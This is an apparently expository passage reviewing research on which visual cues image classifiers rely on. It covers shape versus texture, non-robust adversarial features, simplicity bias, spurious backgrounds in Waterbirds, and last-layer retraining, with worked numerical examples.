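Burgert and colleagues take the opposite approach: they start with ordinary photographs, weaken one cue at a time and see how much accuracy falls. Their measure is

retained accuracy = accuracy with the cue weakened / accuracy on the original pictures.

The researchers chose 50 photographs for each of sixteen categories, mostly those that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of a head or a wheel. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people saw one version of each picture and chose a name from an alphabetical grid, or clicked "not clear".

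| Accuracy retained without | Global shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when images were smoothed to suppress texture, but only 28% when their local shape was broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no built-in texture bias and that standard ones rely on local shape. With a modern training recipe, the same architecture kept 62% of its accuracy when local shape was broken up, so the architecture alone doesn't determine this weakness. CLIP, which learned from captions, came closest to the human results.

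The middle columns are an imperfect comparison of shape and texture. Shuffling pieces creates hard edges that no photograph contains, and these may cause errors. Burgert and colleagues note that some of the modern networks may have been trained on similar damage, since a common training technique blanks out squares of the picture. By their measurements, the filter also leaves about half of the texture information, whereas the 6 × 6 shuffle destroys more than 80% of the shape information.

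The cues a network relies on also vary with the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture in the same way on medical images and on aerial and satellite images. The medical networks depended more on colour, except on X-ray-like greyscale images, and the aerial ones depended more on texture. The aerial result makes sense, because a field seen from above has a texture but hardly any characteristic outline. So a finding that some networks rely on shape doesn't apply to networks in general.

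### Did the two operations do equal damage?

When an operation suppresses a visual cue, the fall in accuracy depends on how much the network uses that cue and on how much useful information the operation destroys. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) try to hold the loss of useful information constant. They show that measures of edges or fine detail can't be used for this, because moving a picture sideways by five pixels sharply lowers its score on standard measures of shape, although the object is as recognisable as before.

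What they match instead is how separable the categories remain. They describe each picture by a fixed set of handcrafted features, which record the strength of patterns at several scales and places, and find the directions along which the sixteen categories of undamaged pictures differ most. In that space they compute

*J* = (spread between category averages) / (spread within categories),

where each spread is a sum of squared distances. The damage done by an operation is then

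SDI = 1 − *J*(damaged) / *J*(clean).

If *J* falls from 4 for the clean pictures to 3 after blurring, for example, the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues weakened texture with Gaussian blur and disrupted shape with grid distortion, which bends the picture. They applied each at many strengths and compared accuracies at similar SDI values. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy to blur than to distortion, which suggests that texture matters more than shape after all.

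The principle is right, and anyone comparing two kinds of damage should adopt something like it. But I'm more hesitant to accept the reversal.

Jiang and colleagues matched the damage but also changed both operations, so the matching may not explain the reversal. At the one pair of settings they used to check the operations, four of the five CNNs already lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion; the ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion. Gaussian blur is also harsher than the bilateral filter. Burgert and colleagues found that blur left 35% of the texture and 66% of the shape, while the filter left 52% and 80%, so some of the accuracy lost under blur may be due to lost shape.

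The index also probably overstates how well the clean categories are separated. Jiang and colleagues reduced each picture to as many as 512 numbers, fitted the space to only 800 clean pictures, and then scored those same pictures in it. Blur and distortion may not reduce this extra separation equally. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the operations, models and features they used. A fairer test of the disagreement would score the shuffled and filtered pictures from the earlier experiment on the same scale.

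### Dominance, reliance and presence

A conflict test measures cue dominance, which is which cue determines the network's answer when two cues point to different answers. A removal test measures cue reliance, which is how much accuracy falls when a cue is removed. The results could therefore disagree even if both tests were perfect.

A small invented network shows how much they can differ. Let *s* be +1 when the shape in a photograph is a bird's and −1 when it is a bat's, and define *t* the same way for texture. The network outputs "bird" when 2*s* + 3*t* is positive and "bat" when it is negative. Suppose shape is always visible and correct in ordinary photographs, while texture is visible and correct in 60% of them. In the other 40%, texture is too blurry to help, so *t* = 0.

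In a conflict image with a bird's shape and a bat's texture, the score is 2 − 3 = −1. The network follows texture in every such image, so its shape bias is zero. If texture is removed from the ordinary photographs, the score is 2*s* and the network still classifies them all correctly. If shape is removed, it classifies the 60% with visible texture correctly and has to guess on the rest, so accuracy falls to 80%. The network always follows texture when the cues conflict, but only removing shape lowers its accuracy, so Geirhos and colleagues' result and Burgert and colleagues' result could both be correct about the same ResNet-50.

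A cue can also be present in the hidden representation without affecting the answer. If the network's rule were 3*t*, the answer wouldn't follow shape when the cues conflicted, and it wouldn't change when shape was removed, but the hidden representation could still include *s*. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work that found that shape can remain encoded in a network's intermediate layers even when it doesn't determine the output.

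A cue's presence in the code matters most for property extension, because a new property gets its own layer of weights. Suppose the code is just (*s*, *t*) and the network learns that an item with code (1, 1) has a new property. By the dot-product formula, another item scores (*s* + *t*)/2, which doesn't depend on the old weights of 2 and 3. An item that shares only its shape with the first scores (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and so does one that shares only its texture. The two cues therefore count equally for the new property, although texture always beat shape for the old label. A shape bias measured on labels a network already knows is thus a poor guide to how it will extend a new property.

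### Whose similarity?

All these tests use cues that people can see and name. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks can also learn from resemblances that people can't see. An adversarial example is a picture that a network misclassifies after a change too small for people to notice. Researchers had tended to regard such mistakes as quirks of the network or of its limited training data.

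Ilyas and colleagues took each photograph in a training set, picked another class at random, and adjusted the pixels slightly until a trained network assigned the photograph to that class. They then relabelled the photograph with that class, so the labels looked like nonsense to a person, who might see a dog labelled "cat". They trained new networks on these pictures alone and tested them on unaltered photographs with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the new networks got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. On a restricted version of ImageNet, they got 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

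In a second, harsher version, every image in a class got the same wrong label, so all the dogs might be labelled "cat". A network that learned from what people can see in the pictures would then call real dogs cats. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the restricted ImageNet.

To explain this, Ilyas and colleagues define a feature *f* as useful if it goes with the correct label *y* (+1 or −1) on average, and as robust if it still does so after the worst small change δ that an adversary may make:

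useful: E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ > 0

robust: E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ > 0.

The altered dog images contained cat features that were useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not a person can see it.

An invented example shows how a tiny change to a picture can change its label. Suppose each picture is described by two numbers, one for its outline and one for a faint pattern. They average 1 and 0.1 for cats, and −1 and −0.1 for dogs. Within each class, the outline has a standard deviation of 1 and the pattern 0.1, so the two are equally good at telling cats from dogs. If they vary independently and follow bell curves, the best classifier weights each by its average for cats divided by its variance, which gives 1 for the outline and 10 for the pattern. A typical cat scores 1 × 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2, and a score below 0 means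 dog. Changing the label therefore takes a shift of more than 2 in the outline, but only just over 0.2 in the pattern. The shift in the pattern is small by the ordinary distance between pictures, but large enough by the distance the classifier has learned to turn the cat into a dog.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a human phenomenon, because networks use predictive features that are fragile under a notion of similarity that people chose. The new networks learned "cat" from altered pictures that looked like dogs and other things, and then applied it to real cats. The networks had only pixels to go on, and the altered pictures resembled real cats in a way that no human rater would report. A triad test that relies on human similarity ratings would therefore wrongly count this as a label overriding looks.

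Later work disputes how real these features are. Ilyas and colleagues report two qualifying results from other researchers. Gabriel Goh found that visible features leak slightly into the randomly relabelled set and explain a small part of the accuracy, and Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. Such images may also be less foreign to people than they seem. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed the labels that machines had given to adversarial images, with accuracy well above chance for most images.

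Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raise a more serious objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They made pictures that contain only the non-robust features of a classifier trained on labels, and trained several kinds of network on them. On Tiny-ImageNet, a network that learned from labels reached 65% of the accuracy it would have had with natural pictures. One that learned without labels, by matching altered copies of the same picture, reached 7%, and one that learned by removing noise from pictures reached 14%. The corresponding figures for pictures made from robust features were 88%, 78% and 86%. Li and colleagues call the non-robust features shortcuts tied to one way of training. Their results count against treating these features as general facts about what cats look like, but the relabelling result still holds, since label-trained networks evidently do use them.

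Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for networks trained one way rarely fool networks trained another way, which complicates the choice of a similarity measure. Similarity measures based on networks trained without labels, or on human ratings, may not capture the resemblance that a classifier uses. Before concluding that a classifier generalises by category, a researcher would therefore also need to compare the images using the internal representations of other networks trained with labels, even though those representations partly reflect the labels.

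## Why does a network choose one cue when several predict the label?

A conflict test can show that a trained network follows a cue such as texture, but not why it learned to. Photograph collections don't help much with that question, because nobody knows exactly how well each cue in them predicts the label. Researchers therefore build training sets in which several cues predict the same label for every item, or nearly every item, and separate the cues only at test. The pale, beaked birds and dark, beakless bats in the first section were an invented set of this kind.

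None of these experiments uses a name as a cue, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether a network generalises by category. They are relevant because an image-only network that has ignored beaks is unlikely to treat a blackbird as a bird.

### Which cue wins when all of them work?

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) gave networks small pictures of simple shapes that varied in colour, size, shape and orientation. In a simplified version with three cues, class 1 contains only small red squares, class 2 only medium-sized green triangles, and class 3 only large blue ovals. They call this a diagonal training set because it fills only the diagonal of a table with colours as rows and shapes as columns. After training, the network is given a small blue triangle. If it predicts class 1, it is relying on size; if class 2, on shape; and if class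 3, on colour.

The test set contains every combination of cues equally often, and Scimeca and colleagues score the network on it once for each cue. The unbiased accuracy for colour is the share of answers that match the class assigned to the item's colour, and the other cues are scored the same way. With three classes, a network that uses only colour scores 100% for colour and 33% for each other cue.

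Scimeca and colleagues trained three different kinds of network (a plain fully connected network, a small convolutional network, ResNet-20, and a vision transformer), each ten times from different random weights. Every network relied most on colour, with an unbiased accuracy near 100% for that cue. The fully connected network and the transformer used only colour, while ResNet-20 also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour was not one of the competing cues, the networks relied most on size. On photographs of faces, they relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. But none of these three cues accounted for the networks' accuracy on faces like those in training, so the networks had probably also found a cue that the researchers hadn't labelled.

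Scimeca and colleagues explain why such different networks rely on the same cue by considering the space of all possible weights, where each point is one complete setting of the network. Many points fit the diagonal set perfectly, some by using colour and others by using shape. If the colour solutions take up far more of the space, training from a random start is more likely to reach one of them.

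To test this, they trained each network to use one chosen cue by showing it all combinations of the cues, labelled by that cue. They then nudged its weights in a random direction and retrained it on data where all the cues predicted the label again. Networks that started with colour returned to colour even after large nudges. Networks that started with shape, size or orientation relied more on colour as the nudges grew.

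The next step is to explain why colour solutions are so common. Earlier theoretical work found that if someone picks a network's weights at random, the probability of getting a function *f* is at most about

2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*),

where *K*(*f*) is the length of the shortest description of *f*, and *a* and *b* are constants. Simple functions can therefore be far more common than complicated ones. Nobody can compute *K* exactly, so Scimeca and colleagues estimated it by the size of the smallest ResNet-20 that could learn each cue with under 1% error. Colour took 1,200 parameters, size 4,600, shape 17,600 and orientation more than 273,000, which is the order in which the networks preferred them.

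This is suggestive, but four cues can be ordered in only 24 ways. The estimate is also not very independent of what it explains, because a cue that a tiny network can learn is more or less by definition easy for that kind of network. The test with nudged weights gave a slightly different order, with shape ahead of size. The bound applies to weights chosen at random, but training does not produce weights that way.

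### What happens to the losing cue?

As the previous section showed, a network may still represent a cue that it doesn't use in its answers, and it could then use that cue when it learns a new property.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested networks on pictures that each combined one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They froze each network and trained a linear decoder, a single layer of weights, to identify each feature from the network's upper layers. Even when the network was untrained, the decoders identified all three features better than chance. They were most accurate for colour, then shape, then texture.

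They then trained networks on pictures in which two features predicted the label perfectly. The feature that was easier to read from the network before training was always easier to read afterwards. When the two features were shape and colour, colour was almost perfectly readable after training and shape much less so. In some layers of AlexNet, shape was even harder to read than before training. The same happened to texture when it was paired with shape.

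This suppression was usually partial, but it could be almost complete in a second experiment, which used lists of 32 zeros and ones instead of pictures. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature from the first half of each list. The hard feature, in the second half, depended on whether exactly one of two entries was 1, so neither entry was informative by itself. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and Hermann and Lampinen varied how often the easy one did.

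The networks preferred the easy feature even when it was right only 80% of the time. Decoders could then no longer read the hard feature reliably, and more powerful nonlinear decoders did little better. Decoders could still recover individual entries from the second half with around 80% accuracy, so the networks had kept some information about those entries but hadn't combined it into the hard feature.

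A linear decoder can also overstate how much a feature would affect the way a network generalises a new property. The decoder can pick out a faint feature because it is trained on many items in which the features vary independently. When the network is taught a property of just one item, it has no such data, and by the dot-product formula each feature counts in proportion to its strength in the codes. A suppressed cue could therefore be decodable and still have almost no influence on which new items the network assigns the property to.

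Hermann and Lampinen found that networks that had learned to report both the easy and the hard feature had internal representations arranged much like those of networks that had learned only the easy one. A similarity measure based on these representations therefore mostly reflects the easy feature, even when the network has learned both.

### How do reliability and ease trade off?

A network can favour an easy cue that is right 80% of the time over a hard one that is right 90% of the time, so its choice depends on more than reliability. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. The paper defines a shortcut as a feature that is more available but less predictive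 than the core feature.

Their artificial data let them set the two separately. Each item has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers:

*z*ₛ = *yμ*ₛ + noise (the shortcut)

*z*c = *yμ*c + noise (the core feature).

The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the two noises may be correlated. Someone who guesses *y* from the sign of one feature is right with probability

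*ρ* = Φ(*μ*),

where Φ(*μ*) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of *μ*. This is the feature's predictivity, and it depends only on *μ*.

The network never sees *z*ₛ and *z*c themselves. It sees a list of 100 numbers,

*x* = *α*ₛ*z*ₛ*u*ₛ + *α*c*z*c*u*c,

where *u*ₛ and *u*c are two random directions and the *α*s set how large each feature is in the input. A large *α* makes a feature more available without making it any more reliable. In some experiments Hermann and colleagues instead buried the core feature by passing it through several layers of a random network first.

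Using the shortcut is not in itself a mistake, because it does carry information. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with an ideal classifier, the rule that makes the fewest errors on data like the training data. They test both on a grid of 900 combinations of *z*ₛ and *z*c. With answers ŷ of +1 or −1, and |·| for size without sign,

reliance = |average of ŷ · sign(*z*ₛ)| − |average of ŷ · sign(*z*c)|

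shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the ideal classifier.

Reliance is +1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature.

In an invented example, an easy cue is right 90% of the time and a hard cue 95%, with independent noise. Then *μ*ₛ = 1.28 and *μ*c = 1.64, and the ideal classifier uses these values to weight the cues. The table compares this classifier with three other rules, first on ordinary items and then on conflict items, where the easy cue takes a value drawn from the other class.

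| Rule | Ordinary items correct | Conflict items correct | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cue only | 95% | 95% | −1 |
| Ideal for the training data | 98% | 70% | −0.39 |
| Easy cue weighted three times the hard one | 96% | 24% | 0.57 |
| Easy cue only | 90% | 10% | 1 |

The third rule has a shortcut bias of nearly 1, yet on ordinary items it scores only two points below the ideal classifier and slightly above the hard cue alone. A developer who tested only on ordinary items would have no reason to reject it. On conflict items, the rule is wrong three times out of four. The ideal classifier also loses 28 points on those items, so a network with no shortcut bias can still fail badly after a shift.

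In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, the core feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time. When the shortcut feature was equally reliable, networks relied more on whichever of the two was more available. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied more on it even if it was less reliable. Adding layers increased the bias towards the shortcut when it was correct 85% of the time and 64 times as large as the core feature.

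The bias also depended on whether the network was linear. Most networks apply a nonlinear function after each layer, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without one, the network is linear. Hermann and colleagues compared networks with the same starting weights and data that differed only in this function. The linear networks came close to the ideal classifier, while a single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to produce a clear bias.

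They also turned the two features into pictures of a circle and a square, whose colours showed the values of *z*ₛ and *z*c. They made a feature more available by enlarging its shape. A ResNet-18 became more biased towards the circle as the circle grew. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the bias persisted even though the circle was less reliable. This may help explain why networks often rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does.

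### Why would nonlinearity matter?

Linear networks show no bias here, even though they learn strong patterns first, as an earlier section noted. A linear network that trains for long enough can make up for a small cue by giving it a large weight. If the hard cue is half the size of the easy one, twice the weight compensates exactly. Availability then affects how soon the network uses a cue, but not how much it uses the cue in the end.

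For nonlinear networks, Hermann and colleagues use an approximation called the neural tangent kernel. A very wide network, once trained, behaves almost as if it compared each new item with the training items using a fixed similarity function, the kernel, and combined their labels based on those similarities. The kernel is the dot product of two inputs for a two-layer linear network, while for a ReLU network it also depends, in a more complicated way, on the angle between them.

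They then ask what happens to the learned function when one feature becomes slightly larger. With the linear kernel, the function is built from a single pattern, so the change makes its outputs larger or smaller without altering how they vary from item to item. With the ReLU kernel there are two patterns, and the change alters their mix. The difference in sensitivity to the two features turns out to be proportional to

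*α*ₛ²*μ*ₛ² − *α*c²*μ*c²,

multiplied by a factor that is always positive. In short, a ReLU network leans towards whichever feature has the larger product of size and *μ*. In the illustration, the easy cue wins once it is more than 1.64/1.28 ≈ 1.28 times as large as the hard one.

That threshold is a guide to the direction of the effect, and I wouldn't put it more strongly.

The difference in sensitivity first appears in the ninth derivative, which suggests a subtle effect. The derivation replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes that items of the same class hardly vary. A cue that is wrong 10% of the time violates this assumption because its two classes overlap.

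Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, object to the same assumption, and show that variation within classes can make even a linear network favour a shortcut. In their setting the shortcut's advantage comes from how many training items carry it. Suppose 45% of the training pictures show pale birds, 5% show dark birds and the rest show bats. If the average pictures of the groups are at right angles to one another and have length 1, a fully trained linear network gives a group with share *π* the weight

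*π* / (*v* + *π*),

where *v* is the average variance within the groups. With a tiny variance of 0.001, pale birds get a weight of 0.998 and dark birds 0.980, so the imbalance hardly matters. With a variance of 0.5, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09. The network has then learned mostly about pale birds, and a blackbird is likely to suffer for it.

This doesn't contradict Hermann and colleagues, because Lim and colleagues' formula describes the best linear fit to unbalanced data, and a measure that compares a network with the best linear classifier would count that as no bias. "Linear networks are unbiased" therefore means only that they show no bias relative to the best linear classifier. In experiments with a ResNet-18 and ordinary image collections, Lim and colleagues also found that shortcuts were less predictive but more available than core features. They measured availability differently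 from Hermann and colleagues, by how closely a feature matches the patterns that the network learns fastest.

### Does the same thing happen with photographs?

Hermann and colleagues tested this with Waterbirds, a set of pictures where land birds and water birds appear in front of land or water. They trained ResNet-18 networks to label the type of bird. The bird matched the label 99% of the time, and they varied how often the background matched it. As the background became more reliable, accuracy rose on pictures where bird and background matched and fell steeply where they didn't. Both changes were much larger than an ideal classifier would show.

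Next, they made the background less available by enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background, or making it grey, blurred or noisy. The networks then relied more on the bird, even though the background predicted the label just as well as before. The same manipulations affected a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet when only its last layer was trained on the new task. That set-up, a new linear layer on top of frozen codes, is close to property extension.

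The comparison with the ideal classifier is harder to interpret here than with artificial data. The ideal classifier receives the type of bird and the type of background directly, whereas the network had to learn to recognise both from about 1,200 pictures. If it could identify the bird only some of the time, relying on the background was partly a sensible response. The manipulations are better evidence because they changed the networks' choices while the background's reliability stayed fixed. A parallel test on photographs of celebrities used "attractive" as the core feature and "smiling" as the other one. That choice is questionable, since a smile may be part of what makes people call a face attractive.

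### Is the winner always the simpler cue?

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, argue that networks have an extreme version of this preference. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple functions, and researchers had mostly seen it as a virtue because it could explain why large networks don't just memorise their data. Shah and colleagues illustrate its drawback with swans and bears. A rule based on colour is simple and nearly always right, but it fails on polar bears, which a more complicated rule based on shape would classify correctly.

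Here, a feature is simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. The boundary needs only one piece if positive items lie above zero and negative items below it, but four if the classes alternate in five bands along a line.

In one data set, a simple one-piece feature and 49 complex five-band features each predicted the label perfectly, but the trained networks used only the simple one. When Shah and colleagues scrambled all 49 complex features, the networks' scores barely changed. When they scrambled the simple feature, accuracy fell to chance. The result was the same with 249 complex features. A network that used all the features would be harder to fool, because an adversary would have to change many of them at once.

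In one dataset, each picture showed a handwritten digit above a photograph, and a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks trained on these pictures relied entirely on the digit, though one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

The networks used the simple feature even when it was less reliable than the complex ones. Shah and colleagues made the simple feature 95% reliable and combined it with seven-band features that were each 100% reliable. The networks scored about 95%. Without the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones from the same number of examples and scored 100%, so they were able to learn the better solution.

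Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with a one-piece feature and a three-band feature. It holds even if the one-piece feature separates the classes by a much smaller gap than the three-band feature does. So a cue's availability can depend on its form as well as its size.

The tests show what can happen when researchers build a very simple feature and very complex ones into the same data. Real features don't come with a count of straight pieces, so *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) aims to give a more general definition of simplicity. The preference for simple features also varies between networks. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that the choice of activation function, such as ReLU, can strengthen or weaken it, and searches for functions that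 suit particular tasks better.

Networks sometimes rely more on a harder cue when the easier one is unreliable enough. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiment with zeros and ones, the easy feature was right 65% of the time and the hard feature 90%. The network learned the easy feature first, then came to rely more on the hard one. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) similarly finds that a visible texture does less harm when it predicts the label less well early in training.

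The amount of data may also decide which cue wins. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A description has two parts: the rule, and the corrections for what the rule gets wrong. For a rule *p* and *N* training examples, the expected length is

*L*(*p*) + *N* · *D*(*p*),

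where *L*(*p*) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and *D*(*p*) the average number of extra bits per label that its errors cost. A simple rule has a small *L*, which matters most when data are scarce. A more accurate rule has a small *D*, which matters more and more as *N* grows.

To return to the illustration, guessing from a cue that is right 90% of the time leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty per label, and from one that is right 95% of the time 0.286 bits. The hard cue therefore saves 0.183 bits per example. If its rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it becomes the better choice of the two after 1,000/0.183, or about 5,500 examples. (A rule that combined both cues might do better still, but would cost more to describe.)

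Marty and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits, where the label depended on whether the digit was below or above 5 and its colour was an easy but unreliable cue. They report that networks switched from one cue to another along the path their theory predicts. Shah and colleagues' networks, by contrast, stuck with a 95% cue when 100% cues were available. They may have had too little data to switch, because enough data to learn a complex cue on its own may not be enough to justify its extra length when a simple cue already predicts most of the labels. Training them on increasing amounts of data would show whether they eventually switch.

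More data won't always favour the core feature, though. Marty and colleagues also stamped their pictures with small watermarks, which helped predict the label only if a network memorised many separate patterns. Their theory predicts that a network with little data will ignore the watermarks, because the patterns take too much information to describe, and use the digit's shape instead. With enough data, the watermarks become worth learning, and the network then fails on pictures from a new source with different marks.

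## Under shift, is the category feature missing or only unused?

A network that classifies a duck in a forest as a landbird may have learned nothing about ducks, or it may have learned to recognise them but given the forest more weight. The difference matters for property extension, because the network can extend a new property by type of bird only if its codes distinguish the types.

Most research on this question uses Waterbirds, the image set in which Hermann and colleagues varied the background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds in front of a forest.

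| Group | Training pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 4% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1% |

The bird and the background are both visible, so Waterbirds compares two visual cues rather than category label with visual similarity. But the waterbird category does include birds that look different, such as albatrosses and mallards.

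Sagawa and colleagues compute average accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training data. A network that used only the background would then score 95% while getting every mismatched picture wrong. A network that misclassified every waterbird on land but no other pictures would lose only about one percentage point. The paper therefore also reports worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

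A ResNet-50 trained in the usual way scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. Its training accuracy didn't reveal this weakness, because it correctly classified all 56 training images of waterbirds on land. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to what a model using only the background would score.

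### Refitting the output layer

To find out whether such a network has learned about the birds, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, replaced only its output layer. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the whole network as usual on the unbalanced pictures.
2. Freeze every layer except the output layer, and throw that one away.
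3. Take a set of held-out pictures, keep all of the smallest group and draw equally many from each of the others, so that the background no longer predicts the bird.
4. Run these pictures through the frozen network and fit a new linear layer to their codes, with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero.
5. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times and average the weights.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. (The starting figure is higher than Sagawa and colleagues' 60.0% because the training settings differed.) Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, which is expected because the background helps on pictures like those in training.

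As an invented example, suppose a code has one entry for the bird, +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and one for the background, +1 for water and −1 for land. If the old output layer has a weight of 1 for the bird and 2 for the background, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the network classifies it as a landbird. In the balanced set, the background matches the bird only half the time, so its weight in the new layer is near zero. The same code now scores about +1, and the network classifies the bird as a waterbird.

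The choice of examples matters in the same way when someone teaches the network a new property. On the dot-product account, if the bird and background entries were equally strong, a property taught on a single waterbird at sea would spread equally to landbirds at sea and waterbirds in forests. If the property were taught on a balanced set, it would spread according to the type of bird.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested their networks on birds against plain grey backgrounds. They varied how often bird and background matched in training, and trained one network only on birds against grey.

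| Training pictures | Worst group, natural backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% matched | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% matched | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% matched | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The right-hand column hardly changes. Once the background was removed, a network that saw no mismatched pictures in this training recognised birds about as well as one trained on balanced data. So the network had the features it needed to recognise birds, but the background had outweighed them.

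The network in the last row had seen no forests or lakes while training on these birds, yet it did about as badly in the worst group as the network trained on 95% matched pictures. So low worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that a network picked up the shortcut from the training set, which is the usual reading. Backgrounds can also confuse a network that has never learned to ignore them.

A more serious limitation is that all these networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, which contains dozens of kinds of bird. They may have learned bird features before the biased training began, in which case the result shows that this training failed to erase those features, not that it taught them. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore ran other tests on networks with random starting weights.

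### When is the feature really absent?

Kirichenko and colleagues used pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. Each had a handwritten 0 or 1 above the core feature, which was another digit (7 or 9), an item of clothing (coat or dress) or a vehicle (car or truck). Shah and colleagues had tested only pictures in which the upper digit always matched the label. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested sets in which it matched 99% or 95% of the time, and in all three cases they fitted a new linear layer to the codes.

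When the shortcut matched the label in every training image, every network scored 0% in its worst group. A new layer trained on the network's codes still recovered the core feature well when it was a digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a vehicle. When the shortcut matched the label in 99% of images, a new layer recovered all three almost as well as a network trained only on the bottom halves could classify them. One exception in a hundred was therefore enough for the codes to distinguish cars from trucks. The core feature was poorly represented only when the shortcut matched the label perfectly and was also much simpler than the core feature.

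Refitting the output layer worked less well for shape and texture. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and refitted its output layer on pictures whose textures had been replaced by style transfer. Shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, while a network trained on such pictures from the start reached 81.4%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. The original network had some information about shape that it wasn't using, but reweighting its existing features raised shape bias far less than training all the layers did.

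Results outside the standard benchmarks are mixed too. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical images and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but leaves the network susceptible to spurious features. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) also treats the method as working only if ordinary training has learned both features.

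*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests methods when the makeup of the rare group differs between training and test. Last-layer retraining did substantially worse on coloured handwritten digits after such a change. On Waterbirds, where the mix of species shifted moderately, most of the methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy.

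This bears more directly than the usual Waterbirds score on whether networks generalise by category or by appearance. A new layer trained on a balanced set learns which features mark the waterbirds in that set. If those are mostly gulls, the same features may not pick out a cormorant. So a network can stop relying on the background and still generalise by how particular species look.

Two papers from 2026 bear on why the core feature gets neglected. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves for a simplified model that the spurious feature is learned faster at first when

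*β*ₛ(2*α* − 1) > *β*c,

where *β*ₛ and *β*c are the strengths of the spurious and core features and *α* is the share of training items on which the spurious feature agrees with the label. At Waterbirds' 95%, the bracket equals 0.9, so a background only about 1.11 times as strong as the bird would get ahead. That fits the 6.7% worst-group accuracy after one pass, although the theorem covers only the start of training and can't say whether the bird catches up.

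*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) retrains both the output layer of a convolutional network and the step that pools features from different positions in a picture before classification. The paper also finds that retraining after the fact complements training methods that learn better features. This suggests that ordinary codes lack some useful information about the core feature, since better feature learning would otherwise add little.

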